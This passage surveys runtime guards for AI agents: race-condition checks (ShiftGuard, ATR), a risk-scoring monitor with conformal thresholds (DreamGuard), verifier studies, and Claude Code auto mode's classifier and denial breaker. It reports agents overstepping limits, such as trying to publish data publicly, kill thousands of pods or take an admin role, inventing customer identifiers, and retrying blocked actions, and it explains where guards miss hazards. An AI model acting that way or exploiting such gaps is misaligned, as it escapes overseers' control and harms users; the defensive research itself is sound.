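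Cordon avoids the problem for local files because the shadow copy gives the agent real answers, but the outbox can't supply a person's reply. If the outage agent has to ask an engineer whether it may restart the payment server, the question must go out before the task is finished. The company could commit everything up to that point and begin a new transaction when the reply arrives, but each check would then cover only part of the task. An agent that sent $1,000 before the reply and $1,000 after it would pass both checks, unless the second check also took account of the first transaction.

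The alternative is to send the message early and compensate if the task later fails, as a saga does, but other people may act on the message in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov argue that this is sometimes the best a system can do, because an agent negotiating for a user can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer.

Some tools can return real results without taking a final action. A price quote from the airline and another from the hotel would have shown that the trip cost €1,600 before the agent booked anything, and a hold with a time limit would have kept the seat while Cordon checked the total. But the airline and the hotel have to offer these functions, and the agent's software needs a way to detect them, which the Model Context Protocol's standard labels can't provide.

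## ShiftGuard: aborts caused by changes that do not matter

Atomix and Cordon hold an agent's actions until a check has passed, and the facts behind an action can change while it waits. Atomix therefore aborts a transaction if anything the transaction read has a new version number. This is cautious, but it also discards work because of changes that are irrelevant to the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShiftGuard, a test that measures how much harmless work such checks stop and what a more selective check lets through.

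### The gap between check and effect

Programmers call the underlying problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A program checks that an action is acceptable, but the state changes before the program acts, so it applies the action to a state it hasn't checked.

Ordinary automation can do a lot of damage this way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025. Amazon runs several copies of a program that updates the network addresses of its DynamoDB database service. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy then ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for the Northern Virginia region, another copy had installed a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one, which a clean-up process then deleted as out of date, leaving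 the address pointing nowhere. Customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours, and some other Amazon services didn't recover until the following afternoon.

Agents make the gap longer because they plan between reading and writing, and may wait hours for a person's approval. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents, and used 66 realistic tasks. It tested three defences, which were rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Together they cut vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

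Approvals can go out of date even without an attacker. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) simulated five systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight simulator steps later.

### One snapshot and three guards

In Zheng and colleagues' main example, an agent is trying to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, so that other systems will use it. The agent reads version 17 of the snapshot's record. The snapshot has passed validation, policy allows the promotion, and nobody has promoted it yet. The safety condition requires all three of these facts to hold and the data to be intact. While the agent is planning, another program changes something.

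The test compares three guards that each check once, at the moment of the write. The any-change guard aborts if anything in the system has changed since the agent's read. The version guard aborts if the record's version number has changed. The condition guard ignores version numbers and aborts only if the safety condition no longer holds.

| What changed | Record's version | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
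|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot failed validation | 18 | Aborts | Aborts | Aborts |
| Someone added an audit note to the record | 18 | Aborts | Aborts | Allows |
| Someone wrote a monitoring note elsewhere | 17 | Aborts | Allows | Allows |

Let P(u, s) be true when action u is safe in state s. An ideal guard blocks the action exactly when P(u, s) is false at the moment of the write. The version guard checks only whether s has changed, not whether P(u, s) is true, so it has to treat the audit note and the failed validation the same way.

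Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, draw the same distinction with a refund. An agent proposes to refund £80 under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. The refund is still fine if the customer's displayed name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or a colleague issues the refund first. All four changes raise a version number. Their system, ATR, records the conditions that justified the action and rechecks only those that a change affects. It then keeps the action, refreshes minor details such as the name, has the agent plan again, or blocks the action.

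### Checking and writing in one command

A guard can still fail if it checks the condition in one step and writes in another, because a change can land between the two. Databases can avoid this by putting the condition inside the write. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the promotion would look roughly like this in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database:

```sql
UPDATE resources
SET    fields = fields || '{"promoted": true}'
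WHERE  id = 'snapshot-42'
  AND  fields @> '{"validation": "passed",
                   "policy": "allowed",
                   "integrity": "intact"}'
  AND  NOT fields @> '{"promoted": true}';
```

The `SET` line is the effect. The lines below it require the record to contain (`@>`) the three listed facts and not to be promoted already. If the record fails any part of this condition, the database changes nothing and reports zero updated rows, which the agent's software can treat as an abort. A version guard would replace the last four lines with `AND version = 17`.

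This works even when two programs write at almost the same time. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, if another program is already changing the same row, the update waits for that program to finish, then tests its `WHERE` condition again on the new contents. If the other program has just recorded a failed validation, the promotion doesn't happen.

### Sixteen operations under forced races

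ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations on a company's computing infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file, granting someone a role and replacing a credential. Zheng and colleagues first released it in September 2026 as a simulation and later added tests on a real PostgreSQL database. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, produced 3,456 proposed actions. The researchers saved these proposals and replayed each one unchanged under every guard, so differences between guards can't come from a model proposing a different action.

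The main database test used scripted proposals that always asked for the correct action. A second program changed the data at the worst possible moment, which was between the check and the write if there was a gap. The test ran each guard through 3,520 trials, of which 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless change and 320 had no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocked after a harmless change | Safe completion, all trials |
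|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check, often called a preflight check, did no better than no check. All 1,600 harmful changes arrived just after the check had passed, and each led to an unsafe write.

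The version guard was safe, but the agent completed less work with it than with no check. The guard's 80% false-positive rate follows from the design of the test, because four-fifths of the harmless changes were to the record itself and a version guard blocks the action after any such change.

The completion figures include 700 trials with a harmful change in which the guards blocked the agent but the other program happened to leave the data in the right final state. Excluding those trials, the agent's own write went through safely 1,920 times under the condition guard, 640 times under the version guard and 320 times under the any-change guard. The condition guard allowed every write that should have gone ahead, and the any-change guard allowed only those where nothing had changed.

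Forced races don't measure how often a change lands in the gap, so in other runs competing changes arrived at random while the agent paused to "think". With one competing program and a pause of 0.05 seconds, the version guard blocked no harmless work in 400 attempts, while the any-change guard blocked 92.5%. With sixteen competing programs, a pause of 0.3 seconds and mostly harmless changes, the version guard blocked 45.5%. Real agents often plan for much longer than 0.3 seconds, so a version guard could stop most of their work on a busy record, though it would do little harm on one that rarely changes.

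The preflight check looks much better in the busy run. It let through no unsafe writes in 400 attempts, compared with 24.2% without a check, because the gap between check and write lasted well under a millisecond. A late check therefore removes most of the danger from slow planning. But Amazon's outage began with a gap that was normally short, so it makes sense to close the gap completely where the database allows.

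The version guard is faster than the condition guard, but the difference is too small to be a reason to prefer it. The median write took 0.10 milliseconds with the version guard and 0.19 with the condition guard. PostgreSQL's strictest transaction setting, Serializable, was equally safe and completed as much work as the condition guard, but it took 0.68 milliseconds and had to retry every time a forced race changed the record.

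### Hazards outside the stated condition

The condition guard blocks a harmful change only if someone has written a condition that covers it. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the condition. Without the clause requiring permission, the guard let through 20% of the harmful changes. Without the clause about the record's operational state, such as whether validation had passed, it let through 16.2%. Removing the clause about intact data made no difference, because the check for duplicates happened to catch the same cases. Reading the permission from a cached copy was as bad as not checking it.

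They also added five hazards that the stated conditions didn't cover, and the guard missed all five. In one, the agent reads that nothing refers to a file, but a new job starts referring to it before the agent deletes it. In another, the agent gives a job more workers after someone else has used up the quota. The references and the quota are in other tables, which the guard's condition didn't cover. In a third, the agent replaces a credential while another replacement is already under way. The credential's own record showed this, so one more clause in the condition would have caught it.

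A version guard would probably have caught the third hazard too, because a replacement in progress changes the record. The best argument for version checks is that they catch changes nobody predicted, as long as those changes touch the record, although they also stop too many actions. A condition guard that is missing a clause can let through actions it should stop, and no alert goes off to show that the clause is missing.

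As a compromise, ATR either sends the agent back to plan again or blocks the action when an input changes and no precise check covers it. It always blocks when the input concerns permission or the action's effect is irreversible. An audit note can pass because someone has listed it as harmless, but an unfamiliar change stops the action. The method still depends on recording which inputs the action relied on. When Lyu and colleagues randomly dropped 10% of the links between an action and its one critical input, about 10% of the unsafe actions got through.

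The condition guard seems clearly better for reversible work on a well-understood record. If the effect is irreversible, a company should probably accept more false positives and abort on any change it hasn't listed as harmless.

### Version numbers supplied by the model

A version guard needs an expected version number. The agent's software can record this number when it reads the data, or the model can include it in its proposed action. The second option is convenient when the model already has to fill in every input to the tool.

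In Zheng and colleagues' replay of the 3,456 proposals, the version guard let through no unsafe writes when it used the recorded version number, but unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of cases when it used the model's number. Suppose the model reads the snapshot at version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If validation then fails, that change moves the record to version 18, which matches the model's wrong number, so the database promotes a bad snapshot.

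In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its cases ended in unsafe writes. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B almost always copied the number correctly. A stronger model would probably make few such mistakes, but there is no reason to rely on it, because ordinary software can supply the value, as it can with idempotency keys.

### What the agent does after a block

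A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues first tested this in the simulation, on 432 decisions that a version guard had blocked. After an ordinary data refresh, the models repeated the action in 44.2% of cases, and 31.9% of those repeats were unsafe because the refreshed data could be as out of date as the original.

A later experiment varied the notice that the model received. In one test, changes were slow to appear in the copy of the data that the agent could read. Models that got a version warning and another look at that copy tried again 81.9% of the time, compared with 1.9% for models told which safety condition had failed. Across all the tests, roughly half of the improvement from a general notice that a condition had failed came from giving the model current data, and the rest came from telling it that the action was unsafe rather than merely out of date. Naming the exact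 condition helped slightly more. The guard still has to check every new attempt because even a well-informed model sometimes repeats an unsafe action.

### Stated confidence as a risk signal

Zheng and colleagues found that the model's stated confidence in each ShiftGuard proposal was close to useless as a risk score. If it had been reliable, a company could have used a simpler rule and stopped any action whose stated confidence fell below some threshold.

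They used a standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen safe action than about a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The three main models scored between 0.41 and 0.57, and two larger ones, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49. About 87% of the proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale, so a threshold could do little to separate them.

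In the simulation, executing every proposal led to unsafe effects in 39.3% of cases. Adding a check whenever confidence was low reduced this only to 39.1%. Checking when the model's repeated answers disagreed reduced it to 30.7%, but checking about as many actions at random reduced it slightly more, to 30.2%. Warning the models that their data might be out of date made no difference to Qwen3-4B or Gemma4-8B. Given the same warning, Phi-4-mini declined to act more often, and its unsafe rate fell from 34.6% to 30.1%.

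A better model wouldn't solve this, because the model can't see the relevant change, such as someone revoking permission. Its stated confidence can at most show how sure it is given what it has read, and is often a poor measure even of that. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

Training can help with the second problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent's confidence could then be used early on to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. That might help a company decide which tasks to give to a person, but it can't replace a check at the time of the write.

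### Conditions held by another service

The single-command check works because the condition and the effect are in the same row. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an update under the default settings sees the latest changes to the row it is modifying but can miss simultaneous changes to other rows. To keep a file's deletion from overlapping with a new reference to it, for example, programs could lock the file's row before adding the reference, but every program involved has to follow this rule.

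When another service holds the condition, the database can't check it. Zheng and colleagues tested asking a separate authorisation service for permission and then making the write without the permission clause. In the forced races, this let through 20% of the harmful changes, the same share as leaving the clause out. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar test in which a refund policy changed between the check and the refund. A database that checked only the order's version issued all 100 refunds. When it also had to confirm the policy's version in the same step, it rejected all 100. Both tests demonstrate a mechanism under repeated, identical conditions, and neither estimates how often this happens in practice.

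Lyu and colleagues' fix requires the system that makes the effect to confirm the policy's version when it does so. If it can't, they suggest that the policy service grant a reservation or lease, a promise that the permission will hold for a limited time. The services could also use two-phase commit, if they all support it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) likewise argues that a lasting effect counts as authorised only if the evidence behind its permission is still fresh when the effect happens.

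Giving each approval an expiry date takes less work. Shraga and colleagues estimate how long an approval will stay valid by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, currently loses 6%, and has been moving by about 1 percentage point per step, an approval lasts 4 steps. This cut the share of expired approvals from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. In the sensor network, it didn't reduce performance, whereas a fixed deadline for every approval made performance noticeably worse. The method suits quantities that change gradually. A supplier's account number changes all at once, so an expiry date could only limit how long the company relies on the old one.

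For the $4,800 payment, the company's database holds the supplier's record, but the bank makes the transfer and won't check the company's conditions. If the order waits in the company's queue, as under try-confirm-cancel, the company can store the approved account number with the supplier's record. A single conditional command could then mark the order as released only if the current account number matches the approved one, so correcting the supplier's phone number wouldn't stop the payment. The account number could still change after the release and before the bank accepts the order, but that gap should normally be far shorter than the hours the order might have spent waiting for approval.

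## DreamGuard: from a risk score to a decision to stop

ShiftGuard checks conditions that are either true or false. For less clear-cut warning signs, a company needs a risk score. An agent's own stated confidence is a poor risk score, so some developers train a separate model to produce one. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents such a model. It scores each tool call before the agent's software runs it, and two thresholds turn the score into a decision to pass, hold or block the call.

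### How the model follows a task

Like Cordon, DreamGuard is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps that each look routine. In Lin and colleagues' example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it.

DreamGuard summarizes the task so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates at every step. Before each call, it predicts how the call would change this summary and computes two scores from that prediction. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether this call would do harm by itself. The accumulating-risk score, which Lin and colleagues call prefix risk, estimates whether the task is heading towards harm.

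The model was trained first to predict what an agent would observe after each action, and then on tasks with a label marking the first harmful step. The target for the accumulating-risk score was 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, about 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps. The score is therefore meant to give about three steps' warning.

Because the summary never grows, a call late in a long task takes no longer to score than an early one. Scoring took an average of 25 milliseconds per call, compared with about 6 and 11 seconds for two rival guards that have a language model reason about each action.

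### From two scores to one decision

One odd reading of the accumulating-risk score shouldn't stop a task, but several moderate readings in a row perhaps should. DreamGuard therefore smooths this score in two ways. If rₜ is the score at step t, the running average aₜ gives older steps less and less weight:

aₜ = β × aₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × rₜ

A plain average of the last few scores, mₜ, reacts faster to a recent rise. DreamGuard then combines both averages with the immediate-hazard score hₜ, using weights w₁, w₂ and w₃:

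Sₜ = 1 − (1 − w₁hₜ)(1 − w₂aₜ)(1 − w₃mₜ)

The combined score S is high if any of the three inputs is high, and several moderate inputs also push it up. The decision rule is short:

- If h reaches the block threshold, block the call.
- Otherwise, if S reaches the hold threshold, hold the call.
- Otherwise, let it pass.

Here is how the rule might work on the $4,800 payment if a criminal had emailed the company a new account number. All the scores and settings are invented. β is 0.5, m covers the last two steps, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the thresholds are 0.60 for a hold and 0.90 for a block.

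| Proposed action | h | r | a | m | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Pass |
| Read the email with the new account number | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Change the number in the supplier's record | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.44 | Pass |
| Order the transfer | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Hold |

A guard that used only the immediate-hazard score would have allowed the transfer, because 0.35 is far below the block threshold. The hold gives someone time to phone the supplier. But the agent has already changed the supplier's record, and DreamGuard can't change it back. To abort the whole task, the company would have to run it inside a system such as Atomix or Cordon and make the commit depend on the score.

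Real scores can change more abruptly. In one published example, an agent has to update a software package with a known security flaw. The combined score rises to 0.34 early on, falls to 0.007 by the seventh action, then jumps to 0.92 when the agent tries to contact the public index of Python packages. DreamGuard holds that call. Almost all of the signal evidently came from this last action. Looking up a package in a public index seems harmless, but the test's labels count it as the hazard.

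### What a stop costs

One way to set a threshold is to compare costs. Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through costs p × C_harm on average, where C_harm is the cost of a missed harm. Stopping it costs (1 − p) × C_stop on average, because a stop is needless only if the action was harmless. Stopping is cheaper when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm).

If a needless stop costs $20 and a missed harm costs $10,000, the threshold is 20 / 10,020, or about 0.2%. Stopping breaks even at this risk because about 500 actions are harmless for each harmful one, and 500 needless stops cost $10,000, the same as one missed harm.

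*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to the allocation of donor kidneys. It writes the threshold as 1 / (1 + β), where β here is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. Its main results use a β of 0.5, which gives a threshold of two thirds. In the payment example, β is 500.

A hold has different costs from a block, because the company pays for the reviewer's time whether or not the action was harmful. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for this case, which is that a language model should hand a decision to a person when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of the error. Suppose a review costs $3 and the reviewer always decides correctly. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the average cost is p × $10,000 for allowing it, $3 for holding it, and (1 − p) × $20 for blocking it. Holding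 is cheapest when p is between 0.03% and 85%, and blocking is cheapest above that.

These calculations need both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes problems that omit one of them, where the correct answer is to report a probability and make no decision. A company that has never estimated the cost of a needless stop can't derive a threshold this way.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the average cost rises as the estimate moves further from the truth in either direction. If a score is always one percentage point too low, an action with a 1.1% chance of harm scores 0.1% and passes. Allowing it costs $110 on average, while stopping it would cost about $20. Raw scores from neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is why *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*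 (2026) calibrates its predictor before applying a threshold. Calibration is especially hard at 0.2%, because checking that one in 500 such actions is really harmful takes many thousands of labelled examples.

### Calibrating on safe tasks

DreamGuard's combined score isn't a probability of harm, so a company can't compare it directly with 0.2%. Lin and colleagues set their thresholds by split-conformal calibration, which works with any score, however badly scaled. It limits false positives and ignores costs. The hold threshold comes from these steps:

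1. Collect n safe tasks that played no part in training.
2. Score every step of each task and keep the task's highest combined score.
3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
4. Choose α, the share of safe tasks that the guard may stop, and use the k-th value as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 safe tasks and an α of 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th value. If a new safe task comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only 5 of those places are above the 95th value, so the chance that the guard stops the task is at most 5%, leaving aside ties. The block threshold comes from the same procedure, with the immediate-hazard score and a smaller α.

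Using each task's highest score matters because a long task gives the guard many chances to make a mistake. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, and 64% over twenty. A company that tested its guard only on single actions could underestimate how many tasks it would stop.

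The guarantee doesn't cover harmful tasks. A guard that assigned scores at random would satisfy it while missing about 95% of the harm. The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a worse threshold. Gao uses a stricter version that gives 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit. For a 5% limit, this takes at least 59 independent safe tasks, because with fewer there is more than a 5% chance that none of them scores in the top 5%.

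With too few tasks, DreamGuard's formula can't keep the false-alarm rate within α. For 10 tasks and an α of 5%, k comes out as 11, but there are only 10 values, so the procedure uses the highest. The chance that a new safe task exceeds it is 1 in 11, or about 9%, not the 5% that was set. Gao's procedure doesn't set a threshold in such cases. When a test with web tasks supplied only 23 safe examples, the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao didn't count the zero false positives as a success. A company in that position should send risky actions to a person until it has more data.

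### When the tasks change

The guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the calibration tasks. If the company adds a tool, changes the agent's model or takes on a new kind of customer, a new task's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the old ranking, so the 5% limit no longer holds.

Gao measured this on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, using monitors that read a model's internal activations. The thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but the two main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The calibration and test sets contained different tasks from the same collection. Gao estimates that the monitor with the 18.7% rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms if both sets had followed the same distribution.

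DreamGuard's own results vary even more. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated it on a collection called SafetyDrift, then applied the same thresholds to three other collections:

| Test set | Unsafe tasks stopped | Safe tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On AgentDojo, the guard stopped safe tasks about eight times as often as on SafetyDrift. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the guard with data from wherever it will run. This recalibration seems essential, and a company should repeat it after every significant change to the agent.

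### Why the online score is lower

In its main result, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe long tasks, on average 3.6 steps ahead of it. The test runs came from SafetyDrift, the collection DreamGuard was trained on, but were separate from the training runs. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe runs, of which DreamGuard would have missed one.

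SafetyDrift may also be an easy test, because the type of task mostly predicts whether a run ends in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of 40 tasks in *SafetyDrift*. Every research and communication run ended in a violation, as did 80% of data-handling runs, but only 3% of debugging runs and 4% of system administration runs did. A guard that stopped every research and communication run and every data-handling run would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly stop 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). DreamGuard's 3.7% false-positive rate suggests that it learned more than the type of task, but its 96.3% figure does not. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns of the same problem in coding, where a predictor given only fixed facts about each task, before the agent started, reached an AUROC of 0.841 at telling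 successes from failures.

The labels are another weakness. The labelling software looks mainly at which tools and files the agent used, and can't check, for instance, whether private details were removed from an email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their software sometimes overestimates the risk of harmless commands, which may explain the hazard label on the package lookup.

In the online test, DreamGuard checked the actions of a live agent running GPT-5.1 with simulated tools. Its safety rate was 72.92% (35 of 48 unsafe cases), and its utility rate was 90.38% (47 of 52 harmless cases). Without a guard, the rates were 18.75% and 94.23%, so DreamGuard protected 26 more unsafe cases but lost two harmless ones. The best other guard, TS-Guard, protected 32 unsafe cases, three fewer than DreamGuard, with the same utility rate.

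The drop from 96.3% to 72.92% comes mostly from the change of test set. The online cases came from ASSE-Security, where DreamGuard had stopped 77.2% of unsafe tasks when it checked recorded runs. At that rate, it would have stopped about 37 of the 48 online cases, and it stopped 35. ASSE-Security also contains more sudden hazards, such as a hidden instruction that takes effect at once, so there is little time for risk to accumulate. On the recorded ASSE-Security runs, DreamGuard intervened before the hazardous step in only 34.8% of unsafe tasks.

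Lin and colleagues set α to 0.6 for the online test, which would allow the guard to stop up to 60% of safe tasks like those in the calibration set. Utility fell only slightly, which again shows that α is a poor guide to how the guard will handle unfamiliar tasks, though this time the error favoured the company.

Whether such a guard is worth having depends on how common harmful tasks are. With the rates from the recorded ASSE-Security runs and the earlier costs of $20 for a needless stop and $10,000 for a harmful task, the guard breaks even when about one task in 4,000 is harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it prevents about $7.70 of harm per task and causes about $2 of needless stops. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it prevents only about $0.77 of harm per task, while needless stops still cost about $2.

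### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A correct stop still leaves the task unfinished. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and highlighted evidence that blocking unsafe actions rarely leads to a task completed safely. They rated its certainty as very low because it comes from a single study.

That study is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench's simulated airline and shop, and two small open models. A verifier, which was the same model with different instructions, checked each proposed action against the rules and sent bad ones back for revision. It intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but the agents rarely completed a task without breaking a rule somewhere:

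| Model and domain | All successes, without and with the verifier | Safe successes, without and with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarise the claim as being that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success. The table doesn't support that, because the rate was already close to zero without the verifier and didn't fall in any of the four settings. It shows that weak agents still rarely succeeded safely with blocking, which used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

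The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one case, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. A verifier that only reads text has trouble telling an invented identifier from a real one. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't retrieved earlier in the session.

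Fixed checks of this kind did much better in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026). The paper used a newer version of the airline test, in which the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Four short programs checked each proposed change against the policy and the current database. With the small model GPT-4o mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks completed successfully in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

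Almost all of the gain came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The check on baggage allowances blocked 42 requests, only 2 of them correctly, so even fixed rules need their false-positive rates measured. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, the added checks did not improve results.

Differences between the tests help reconcile the two studies. In the airline test, a forbidden cancellation leaves the final database wrong, and the right outcome is often probably to leave the booking alone, so one block can turn a failure into a success. Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule at any point, which one correct block can't ensure. The fixed checks also read the database, so a customer's false story couldn't change their result. In one task built around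 such a story, agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

Agents may do better if the guard offers an alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The $4,800 payment may have no acceptable substitute, though, in which case the best result is a clean abort. A company that judges its guard only by completed tasks would count the abort as a failure.

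An agent that can't find an alternative may keep trying. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent repeatedly ran into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Sah and colleagues allowed three tries per turn and then let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue. This happened in 28 conversations, only one of which ended in success. A payment should instead stay blocked after the third refusal.

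## Claude Code auto mode: blocking single actions and counting denials

The guards described so far are mostly research prototypes, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one that developers use every day. Claude Code used to offer three main choices: approve commands by hand, set up a sandbox, or switch off the permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a fourth, called auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether each risky call may run. If the classifier blocks too many calls, a circuit breaker trips.

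### Which calls the classifier reviews

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code checks the user's own rules first. A deny rule blocks any matching call, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running a project's tests, lets matching calls through. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one covering every Python command, because an agent could run almost anything under them.

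Auto mode then allows most read-only calls and most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic allows these edits because developers can review them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is prompted to lean towards blocking. If the filter clears a call, the call runs. If the filter flags it, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict decides whether the call runs. Most calls clear the filter, so the slow stage rarely runs.

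The default rules cover many actions, including production migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data externally. One rule blocks the agent from deleting a data store that it didn't create and the user didn't name. The PocketOS agent's request to delete a volume would have matched that rule. But the classifier wouldn't have reviewed the agent's earlier read of the file containing the token.

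Under Anthropic's configuration guide, a few rules are absolute, such as the one against leaking data. A user can override the others by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

### What the classifier can't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results such as web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions for it. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of real overreach by the agent. When it received only the tool calls, it let through the least harm but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

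The drawback is that the classifier has little information about the objects an action affects. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. The fixed checks that worked well in the simulated airline had an advantage because they could read the booking database.

A freeze like Lemkin's would restrain the agent more in auto mode than it did at Replit. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block, and the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding for itself that it's time to push. However, the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a hard guarantee.

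### Denials, retries and the breaker

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result. The refusal includes a reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. The session then continues, because ending it at every false positive would make long tasks impractical. After a false positive, the agent usually needs only one retry.

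Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three examples from inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked all three, and the agent then either found a safer method or checked with the user. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what kinds of harm auto mode can stop but not how reliably it stops them.

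An agent that doesn't find a safer method may keep trying blocked actions, so Claude Code counts denials, and the breaker trips at three in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change either threshold. If a user is present, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, much as a successful trial call closes an ordinary circuit breaker.

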